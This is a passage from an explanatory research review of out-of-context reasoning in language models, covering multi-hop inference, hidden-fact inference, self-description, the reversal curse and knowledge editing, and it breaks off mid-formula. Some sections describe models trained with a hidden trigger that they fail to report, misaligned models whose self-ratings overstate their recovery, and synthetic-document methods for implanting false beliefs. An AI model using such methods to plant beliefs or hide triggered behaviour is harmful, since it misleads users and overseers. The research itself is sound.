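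These looped models all learned from single facts and from questions of two or more hops followed directly by their answers, with no intermediate steps written out. Looping therefore makes out-of-context reasoning stronger, but the reasoning stays inside the network and is no easier for a person to read.

### Supplying the steps in training

Other methods use written steps in training but are designed to leave them out of the answer. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on real-world two-hop questions, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. One test supplied the necessary facts through fine-tuning, and the other limited the questions to facts the model already knew.

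| Method | Written steps in training | Steps in words when answering | Facts supplied | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | 33% | 32% |
| iCoT | Yes, gradually removed | No | 29% | 36% |
| Coconut | Yes, gradually replaced with hidden states | No | 34% | 33% |
| Thinking States | Yes | Yes, outside the context window | 55% | 43% |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes | 55% | 43% |

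Two methods trained the model on written reasoning steps but had it answer without writing them at test time, and this training helped little. iCoT gained four points when the model already knew the facts, but did worse than direct answering when the model learned them through fine-tuning.

Thinking States matched chain of thought and was about 1.2 times as fast. It processes the question a few tokens at a time. After each group, a small added module uses hidden states from near the top of the network to write a short thought in words, such as the name of the bridge entity. A second module compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next tokens near the bottom of the network.

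Thinking States addresses several possible causes of failure at once. The bridge entity starts as words, the model can use its lower layers again, and it has more computation available. The result therefore can't show which cause had been limiting the model. It also doesn't show that the model can combine facts without writing anything, because Thinking States writes the steps in a separate channel. A tester who checks only the context window may mistake such an answer for out-of-context reasoning, even though the system has written out the bridge entity in plain English.

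## Testing whether a model infers a rule from many training examples

The inductive form of out-of-context reasoning draws on many training documents, whereas a two-hop question needs only two facts. In one test, a model trains on documents that each give the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, "City 50337". If the unnamed city is 16,900 km from Sydney, it must lie on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from Santiago narrows this to two points, and its distance from a third city usually leaves only one, which is Paris. A model that trains only on such distances and then names Paris must have combined several of them.

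It may have done so during training, because weights that treat City 50337 as Paris predict all the distances at once. Evans describes this as the model learning a way to compress the data.

### Designing the test

The procedure in *Connecting the Dots* starts with a hidden fact, such as the formula of a function or the identity of a city labelled "City 50337". The tester generates training documents that depend on this fact but never state it, fine-tunes the model on them, and then asks a different kind of question, such as which country City 50337 is in. The prompt contains none of the training examples, and the model must answer without a chain of thought.

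A right answer proves little without a control, because a model may guess "Paris" for any unknown city. Comparing it with the untrained model doesn't always help, since that model often refuses to answer questions about a city it has never heard of. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a stricter baseline for most of their tests. They measured how often the trained model gives the same answer when the question names a different hidden item. With 19 hidden functions, this baseline is about 5% (1/19) if the model always names one of the 19. It is lower, and so easier to beat, if the model sometimes gives irrelevant replies. They also repeated the fine-tuning with new random names, in case a name happened to suggest an answer.

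A tester should also check how much the prompt reveals. In the city test, the instructions in both training and testing explained that a GPS company had given ID numbers to cities around the world. The model had to infer which city each number stood for, but not that the numbers stood for cities.

### Cities, functions and coins

Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities in these examples were all at least 2,000 km away, and the distances included random errors of up to 200 km, so that the model couldn't match them to exact figures from pretraining. The model named the right city 56% of the time.

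The model also had to choose a common local food from five options, four of them from nearby countries. It gave the correct food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The question requires two hops, combining a fact the model had inferred with one it already knew. Balesni and colleagues' Llama model also succeeded with this combination.

The 56% figure is for easy cases, because the researchers deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even after training on distances to other places in Turkey. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city.

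For the hidden functions, each training document was a short Python program that printed a function's output for one input. The functions had random names such as "rkadzu". After training, GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions of most of the simple functions and, in a separate run, even of x + 883. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it had not been trained to do this. It did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2.

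It is hard to explain why the model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function added a small number without being able to say which. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues wrote a post about the paper, and one of them reported in the comments that defining a function correctly had a correlation of only about 0.16, across models and functions, with computing it correctly for inputs outside the training range. A tester should therefore measure both, since success at one only weakly predicts success at the other.

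The coin test needs the most evidence. Each document reports a single flip, and telling a 70%-heads coin from an 80%-heads coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5, half on each kind of coin, and asked each copy which kind it had. All 24 preferred 80%, which was correct for only half of them. But the copies trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and this difference let the researchers classify 22 of the 24 correctly. The models had therefore retained information about the coin's bias that was not apparent from their top answers. One possible reason they all preferred 80% is that they had learned exaggerated odds. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads more than 90% of the time.

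Another task has eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training document states whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even, and the test asks for the value of a single variable. GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing. Some values could be found without solving a system of equations, because a variable could appear more than once in a sum, and one that appears twice doesn't affect whether the total is odd. In about 18% of the five-variable sums, everything cancels except one variable, so the document in effect states its value.

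All these tasks attach the hidden fact to a name, which gives the model an obvious place to store it. So Treutlein and colleagues tested a version without names, where each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions. When GPT-3.5 had to pick both functions from a list of five, it did badly, but better than the baseline. The model can therefore learn something without a name, though a name evidently helps.

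GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring the rule on all four tasks tested on both models. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there didn't come from learning the examples more accurately.

### When the model makes the inference

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned on them, and asked for an immediate answer. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and sums of variables. Giving it 200 examples instead of 10 made little or no difference.

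This suggests that the fine-tuned models made the inference during training. If GPT-3.5 can't identify a city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them in one forward pass. This argument depends on the model doing badly when the examples are in its prompt. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the city distances in its prompt, though not as well as the fine-tuned models. A current model might do better still, and its success after fine-tuning then wouldn't show whether it had made the inference during training or while answering. The researchers also chose tasks that they expected to suit fine-tuning, and didn't try to improve the prompts.

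### Acting on a description

The chatbot experiments by Berglund and colleagues test the reverse, whether a model will follow a rule stated in its training data. The training documents describe seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The documents contain no example replies from any of the seven. At test time, the prompt asks for Pangolin's reply to an English question and doesn't mention German.

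GPT-3 failed this test after training on 300 identical copies of each description. It performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when the training data instead contained 300 paraphrases of each description. Examples of other chatbots following their own descriptions did not help unless the training data also included paraphrases.

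The 17% is weak evidence that GPT-3 could act on descriptions in general, because it is an average over seven tasks. A model that mastered one task and failed the other six would score 14%. Recalling the descriptions was much easier. Even the smallest models learned to answer questions they hadn't seen in training about what each chatbot did, but the ability to act on the descriptions improved mainly with model size.

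When the prompt named only the company that made the Pangolin chatbot, the model had to combine two documents, and the best score was 9%. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs more than others, can turn a weak tendency of this kind into a strong one. Berglund and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin. It earned up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 more for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model already trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached about 9.2. An otherwise similar model that had not seen the descriptions never earned the bonus,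 and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that a model sometimes produces, and the descriptions presumably made German replies common enough to be rewarded.

### Learning which sources to trust

Documents on the same subject often disagree, so a model could also infer which sources to believe. Berglund and colleagues tested this with two invented news outlets that described the same chatbots differently. For 40 of the chatbots, further documents showed which outlet was right, and the test asked about 20 others. When one outlet, TechNews, had been right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description in 92% of cases. But the model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

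Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether inferring a rule from training examples changes what a model learns later. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions of random strings, each preceded by one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers in the rest of the data. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers would give xyz's occupation as queen. Definitions with the second tag always disagreed with the answers.

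In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings. It learned to predict definitions with either tag equally well, but its later answers agreed more often with those that had the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference, and the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs.

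In a variation, the tags correctly indicated whether a definition was true for 95% of the strings, rather than all of them. False definitions with the reliable tag then influenced the model's answers more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, so the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable tag. A new source shouldn't be trusted more than one that has always been right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this result, although the model did do better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages of training. The experiment is good evidence that the model learned to treat the two original sources differently, but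 weaker evidence that it learned to trust one of them.

They consider two mechanisms. The first stage may leave the weights in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves the answers to questions about it. In support of this, they found that learning a definition and learning the matching answers changed the weights in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. Alternatively, the model may store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. If it checked the tag when answering, the tag should be readable from its hidden states, but a simple classifier could not find it there.

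### Models that describe their own behaviour

The hidden rule can also be a habit the model acquires in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The training data never mentioned risk, yet the models later described themselves as risk-seeking.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with open-weight models. A Gemma 2 model trained on risky choices described itself accurately in all of its replies to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. A Qwen model trained on insecure code reported this in 82–85% of its replies. In a third test, Gemma was trained on a game in which it had to get another player to say a secret word without using the word itself.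 It then identified the word 56–72% of the time, depending on the word and the training method.

Self-descriptions can also follow changes in behaviour, at least roughly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made GPT-4.1 models more harmful by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between how harmful a model was and how harmful it rated itself was 0.79. But the ratings recovered more than the behaviour did. After retraining on correct trivia, the models' average harmfulness was still 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their average self-rating had fallen to 0.14, which would have suggested that the problem was largely solved. According to *Introspection Adapters*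 (2026), self-description is generally unreliable unless a model is trained for it.

A model may describe itself accurately without relying on self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations covering traits such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour (0.24). Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behaviour just as well (0.28).

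For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent control is to ask the same questions about other people or chatbots. If a model trained on risky choices also describes a cautious accountant or a rival company's chatbot as risk-seeking, the training has made it more likely to talk about risk in general, and its answer about itself isn't evidence that it learned something specific to itself.

### The steering-vector explanation

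Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose an explanation of this kind. (This is a different Wang from the one whose small transformers learned to combine facts long after memorising them.) They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to them. A layer that used to compute Wx from its input x now computes

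(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

leaving aside a scaling constant. The added term BAx can be different for every input. Wang, Engels and colleagues compared it at 40 token positions, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It nearly always lay along a single line. In effect, fine-tuning had replaced the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. Researchers call v a steering vector. When Wang, Engels and colleagues left out LoRA and trained such a vector directly, the model did as well as before or better on the risk, city and function tests.

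This gives a simple explanation of the risk result. Gemma already represents the idea of risk, which affects both its choices and its words. Pushing the hidden states towards this representation makes the model choose the gamble and call itself a risk-taker. The model doesn't need to review its choices and draw a conclusion from them. The logit lens supports this explanation, since the vector from a model trained on safe choices pointed towards "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

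Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector was also enough for the insecure code and the secret words. The table gives the share of replies in which the model described itself accurately.

| What the model learned | LoRA on all layers | Smallest LoRA, one layer | Vector taken from the smallest LoRA | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
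| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The last column is the most informative. In the smallest form of LoRA, B has only one column, so everything it adds to the layer's output must lie along a single direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues used a larger form that allowed 64 directions, so their finding that it used only one is much stronger evidence.

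The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and adding one of them had little effect on self-description in the other domain. Fine-tuning therefore didn't seem to give the model a general ability to describe itself.

The account fits the cities and functions less well. For these, Wang, Engels and colleagues added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, so it gave "City 50337" a meaning without changing how the model processed everything else. It is also unclear what the vector contains. It bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's hidden states for the real name and for the code name, which was the obvious candidate, and retraining from another random start gave a different vector. The vector they extracted for Tokyo corresponded to meaningless word fragments.

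In another task, the model takes risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and then has to report that it has a trigger. The model failed to report it with both LoRA and a vector, so the task can't show whether a vector would be enough. But the vector did make the model's choices depend on the trigger, even though the vector was the same for every prompt, so a constant change inside a network can evidently produce behaviour that varies with the input.

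Wang, Engels and colleagues did not test the coins, the sums of variables, the unnamed functions, the chatbot descriptions or the source tags, so extending the explanation to any of these is a guess.

### Whether the word "reasoning" still fits

A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' post had made a similar argument before the steering-vector experiments. The commenter argued that a model can already describe the function x − 176 before fine-tuning, so it must already represent that function. On this view, thousands of small updates strengthen the link between the name "f" and this representation, and the model's later answers about f all draw on pretraining. The commenter found the result unsurprising and doubted that it should be called "reasoning". One author accepted that this could explain the results, but pointed out that the models learned to predict outputs much more reliably than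 they learned to state the rule. If training only had to make the link, a model that could predict the outputs should also be able to state the rule.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the steering-vector result, arguing that a model that calls itself risk-seeking after researchers add only a vector must be detecting something about its own internal state. That is possible, but the vector could also just make the word "risk" more likely. Asking the model about other people would help to distinguish these explanations. The paper also describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues that gives stronger evidence of self-knowledge. They trained GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to several attributes, and the model could then report those weights accurately, which it could not do if training had only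 made one concept more likely.

"Reasoning" is a fair description of the city result under Evans's definition, which allows the inference to happen during training. Identifying Paris requires evidence from several documents, so it is an inference even if it happened mostly during training and the model only looks up the name when asked. "Generalisation" is a better word than "reasoning" for the risk result, because every training example already shows the model taking a risk, which leaves little to infer.

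## Judging what a model knows

Testers usually check whether a model knows a fact by asking for it directly, but a correct reply shows only one of the abilities people mean by "knowing" it. The table gives five ways to test whether a model knows that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, an invented fact from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

| Ability | Test |
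|---|---|
| Reciting the fact | Give the start of the training sentence, "Daphne Barrington is the director of", and let the model finish it. |
| Answering a question in new words | "What is Daphne Barrington known for?" |
| Answering in reverse | "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" |
| Combining it with another fact | Teach the model separately when the film came out, then ask for the year that Barrington's film came out. |
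| Learning something new from it | Teach the model that several other film directors have a crab as their emblem, then ask for Barrington's emblem. |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the Llama model that Balesni and colleagues tested recalled pairs of invented facts almost perfectly but combined them no better than chance.

### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

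In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li separated the first two abilities in an early part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that later included the short birth-year test. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date and an employer, in a fixed order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

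With one biography per person, a model could recite the text almost perfectly, getting the first token of each detail right more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times still failed. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

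To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the details from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name. The model had evidently linked the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person, so a question containing only the person's name was not enough for it to recall the employer. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could read nearly every detail immediately after the person's name.

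Training on varied text about some people also made the model better at answering questions about others who had only one biography in the training data. How often a fact appears in training is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can use it.

A model may also be able to give a whole answer but not part of it. In the next part of *Physics of Language Models*, models that correctly gave a full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, often failed when asked for the year alone. The year always came last in the training text, so the models apparently had to write the month and day first.

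### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. One set of facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
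|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

When given a description it had seen only after a name, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one from the training data. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help. But GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact in its prompt, so the failure is specific to facts in the weights.

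There is a similar gap with real facts. When asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information. But Llama 1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

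Allen-Zhu and Li also found the reversal curse in models trained from scratch. Given all six details about a person, their models almost never produced the person's first name unless the pretraining text had put details before names. *Physics of Language Models* also reports that GPT-4 supplied the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time.

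A reverse question is fair only if the original fact supports it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the question must use the correct inverse relation, not just swap the two entities. "Rex is a dog" does not imply that a dog is Rex. Many people share a birthday, so the question of who was born on a given date may have several right answers.

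The reversal curse matters for two-hop tests because a question may require recalling a fact in the opposite direction from the one the tester checked. To say where Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was born, a model must first identify her son as Tom Cruise. Checking that it can name Cruise's mother doesn't show that it can do this.

### What causes the curse and what removes it

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is what training rewards. When a model learns to predict the film after "Daphne Barrington", it may add information about the film to its representation of her, but that step does not reward it for adding information about her to its representation of the film.

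Evidence from other training methods supports this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each passage both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. But this method shows the model the reverse order directly, so the model doesn't have to deduce anything.

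A model trained to overcome the reversal curse may not store each fact in a single form that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words using the text on both sides. With this training, BERT-Large reached 86.4% accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities. Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0% with a related method, which shows the model a sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, so the models had to be trained to predict Barrington from her film.

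The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts in Gemma, or from two facts about the same entity in BERT. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction separately, although a linear classifier could have missed a more complex link. They tested only small models.

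Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to get a model to produce some reversals without training it on the reverse facts. Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer, in which a matrix represents the links between names. Among the matrices that fit the training data, gradient descent favours one with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A simplified version with one couple, Alice and Bob, shows why the small norm matters, with x as the strength of the reverse link, from Bob to Alice.

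| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is Alice** | a | x |
| **Answer is Bob** | 1 | b |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires only the 1. The norm is smallest when every other entry is zero, so x = 0 and the model can't name Bob's wife. Now add statements that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which make a and b equal to 1. For x up to 1, the square of the norm is

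(x − 1)² + 4

This is smallest at x = 1, so the reverse link appears even though no training statement contained it.

Such statements did not work in a real language model, Llama 3.2 1B. Ma and colleagues had more success training it on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of the original fact. The model then answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with none after training on the original facts alone. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay.

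The sentence about Alice's husband adds no information, since it is true of any married woman. But it makes the model predict "Alice" after a description of Bob, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding about what the model must be trained to do. The model can also get this sentence right by copying the name from the question, and early in training it usually answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

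### Facts that support new learning

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze separate active facts from inert ones by replacing the answers of a known relation with arbitrary labels. If the relation links places to continents, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tune the model on statements like these, for example that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel shows a crab. They then ask for the emblem of Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. They never tell the model that the emblem depends on the continent, so it can get Munich right only by using what it learned in pretraining about where the cities are.

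They did this for 70 relations in each of 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each model recalled the original relation and how linearly readable that relation was. To measure readability, they took the hidden state at the last token of a name such as "Paris", reduced it to 16 numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them. They scored the classifier on places left out of its training.

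The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy on the new relation. The ranges cover the 11 models.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Correlation with later generalisation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87–0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79–0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40–0.58 |

Squaring these correlations shows that readability accounts for 76–85% of the variation between relations, and recall for 40–55%. With all the study's controls applied together, the correlation for readability was still 0.70–0.82.

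The models' mistakes also matched the classifier's predictions more than the pretrained model's recall. A model that gives Munich the zebra, for example, has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The classifier's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's own three most likely answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors therefore had some other cause.

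Mehri and Schütze's result is only a correlation, because they did not test whether making facts more readable also made them more useful. The classifier and the fine-tuned model also do much the same task, since both learn from examples to sort the same places into the same groups. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment comes closer to showing a cause, because adding varied biographies made the details readable at the person's name and also let the model answer questions about those details.

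### Edited facts and their implications

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model, such as the team Lionel Messi plays for. If an edit moves him from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should name the new team when asked, and it should also give a different country of residence.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark RippleEdits to test such consequences. One example edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy after editing with each of three methods, averaged over three sets of edits.

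| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical implication | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| The new fact as the first hop | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| The new fact as the second hop | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 14% | 38% | 39% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 34% | 38% | 39% |

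The researchers ruled out failed edits and missing knowledge as causes of these failures by counting only edits that had changed the model's direct answer, and only test questions that relied on facts the model had known before the edit. Larger models did better, but their average scores were still modest. The edits did carry over to other names for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson, at least 86.8% of the time.

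The scores for the first and second hops are similar, whereas most earlier results suggest that a new fact is harder to use as the second hop. The scoring may hide a difference because it accepts the right name anywhere in a reply of up to 20 tokens, which would let the model write the bridge entity before the answer.

Models did better when the new fact was in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", than when it was edited in with ROME. The difference averaged 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. When LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. More often it gave no answer or a different wrong one, so the edit had affected related facts without updating them correctly. Cohen and colleagues also mention MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues from the same year, which tests models on multi-hop questions after an edit.

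### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

An edited model may repeat a new fact but drop it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure what they call belief depth, which is whether an implanted fact affects related answers, survives challenges and is represented like a true fact in the model's hidden states. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods.

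AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights, did badly on most tests. A persuasive prompt made the model use the false fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. The best method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained this way to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven. Telling such models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles made little difference, and neither did letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens.

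Training instilled facts less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. When asked to find the error in a text, it identified the law as false, so whether it "believed" the law depended on the test.

The hidden states also gave mixed results. A standard classifier for true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true, except the most absurd ones. A stricter classifier, trained on a mixture of implanted and genuine facts, detected most of the false statements but missed the most plausible ones.

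These results are weaker evidence about what a model can infer from a new fact. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from descriptions that included some of each fact's implications, so the model may have already read some of the conclusions it later gave. The tests also allowed replies long enough for the model to write out its reasoning. AlphaEdit received a list of single-sentence changes instead of thousands of documents, which may explain part of its poor results. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description, much as varied biographies had helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

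### Two errors in testing

A tester who relies on a model's recall of individual facts can overestimate how usable that knowledge is, and then mistakenly blame a failed two-hop answer on the model's ability to combine facts. Asking for each fact in several wordings, as Yu and colleagues did, prevents some of these mistakes. The tester should also ask for each fact in the direction the two-hop question needs.

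The opposite error is to conclude from a failed two-hop answer that the model lacks a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li gave 100 degree subjects an arbitrary ranking and trained a model to say which of two people had studied the higher-ranked one. The model could name people's subjects 98% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 53.9% of the time, against 50.5% for guessing. When it wrote down both subjects first, it was right 99.6% of the time. (Wang and colleagues' small transformer did eventually learn to compare ages without written steps.)

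GPT-4 made similar mistakes with real people. It recalled 99% of the birth dates in a set of Wikipedia biographies, but when asked to compare the dates of people born between 1900 and 1910 without writing them down, it was right only 52.3% of the time. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models are much better at combining facts they recall.

Written steps can even get around the reversal curse if the model can reach the answer another way. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the text in its training data. Most novels have no such numbers, so written steps may not help a model find the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, even if it can recite that sentence when given the one that precedes it.

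## Predicting what a model will conclude from its training data

A developer can read a dataset before fine-tuning a model on it, but the trained model may still acquire beliefs or behaviours that no document in the dataset describes. Some follow logically from the data, others extend a pattern that may be accidental, and a few have no obvious connection to the data.

### Valid and spurious conclusions

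Huang and colleagues argue that a single mechanism produces both sound conclusions and false ones. Suppose a model is trained on statements that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. Concluding that Raul speaks French is then a reasonable inference. Now suppose the statements are that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in France. The same step leads the model to conclude that Raul codes in Java, which Huang and colleagues count as a hallucination.

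They fine-tuned five open-weight models on facts about invented people. Each experiment paired five facts, such as five cities, with five implications, such as five languages. They trained the models on the fact for every person but the implication for only 20%, then tested them on the implication for the other 80%. The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates (the five facts and the five implications), where 0 is best.

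| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

All five models did almost perfectly with real languages, though they probably knew from pretraining which language people speak in Paris. Gemma did nearly as well with the spurious pairings. The other results are harder to interpret. Guessing among all ten candidates gives an average rank of 4.5, but a model that has learned only that the answer is a language would average 2.0. Compared with that 2.0 baseline, Mistral and Qwen show no sign of having learned the wrong languages. Llama's average of 1.18 is about what a model would score if it ranked the real language first and the wrong one second,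 so Llama may have learned the new link while keeping the old one.

"Hallucination" is also a harsh word for some of these answers. Everyone in France whose programming language appears in the data codes in Java, so Java is a sensible guess for Raul. The problem is that the model may state this guess as a fact.

#### Why training links Raul to Java

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer transformer that has a single attention head and no MLP. Two of its matrices, the output matrix and the value matrix, act together as a product W. The model's score for answer a, given subject s and relation r, is

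W(a, s) + W(a, r)

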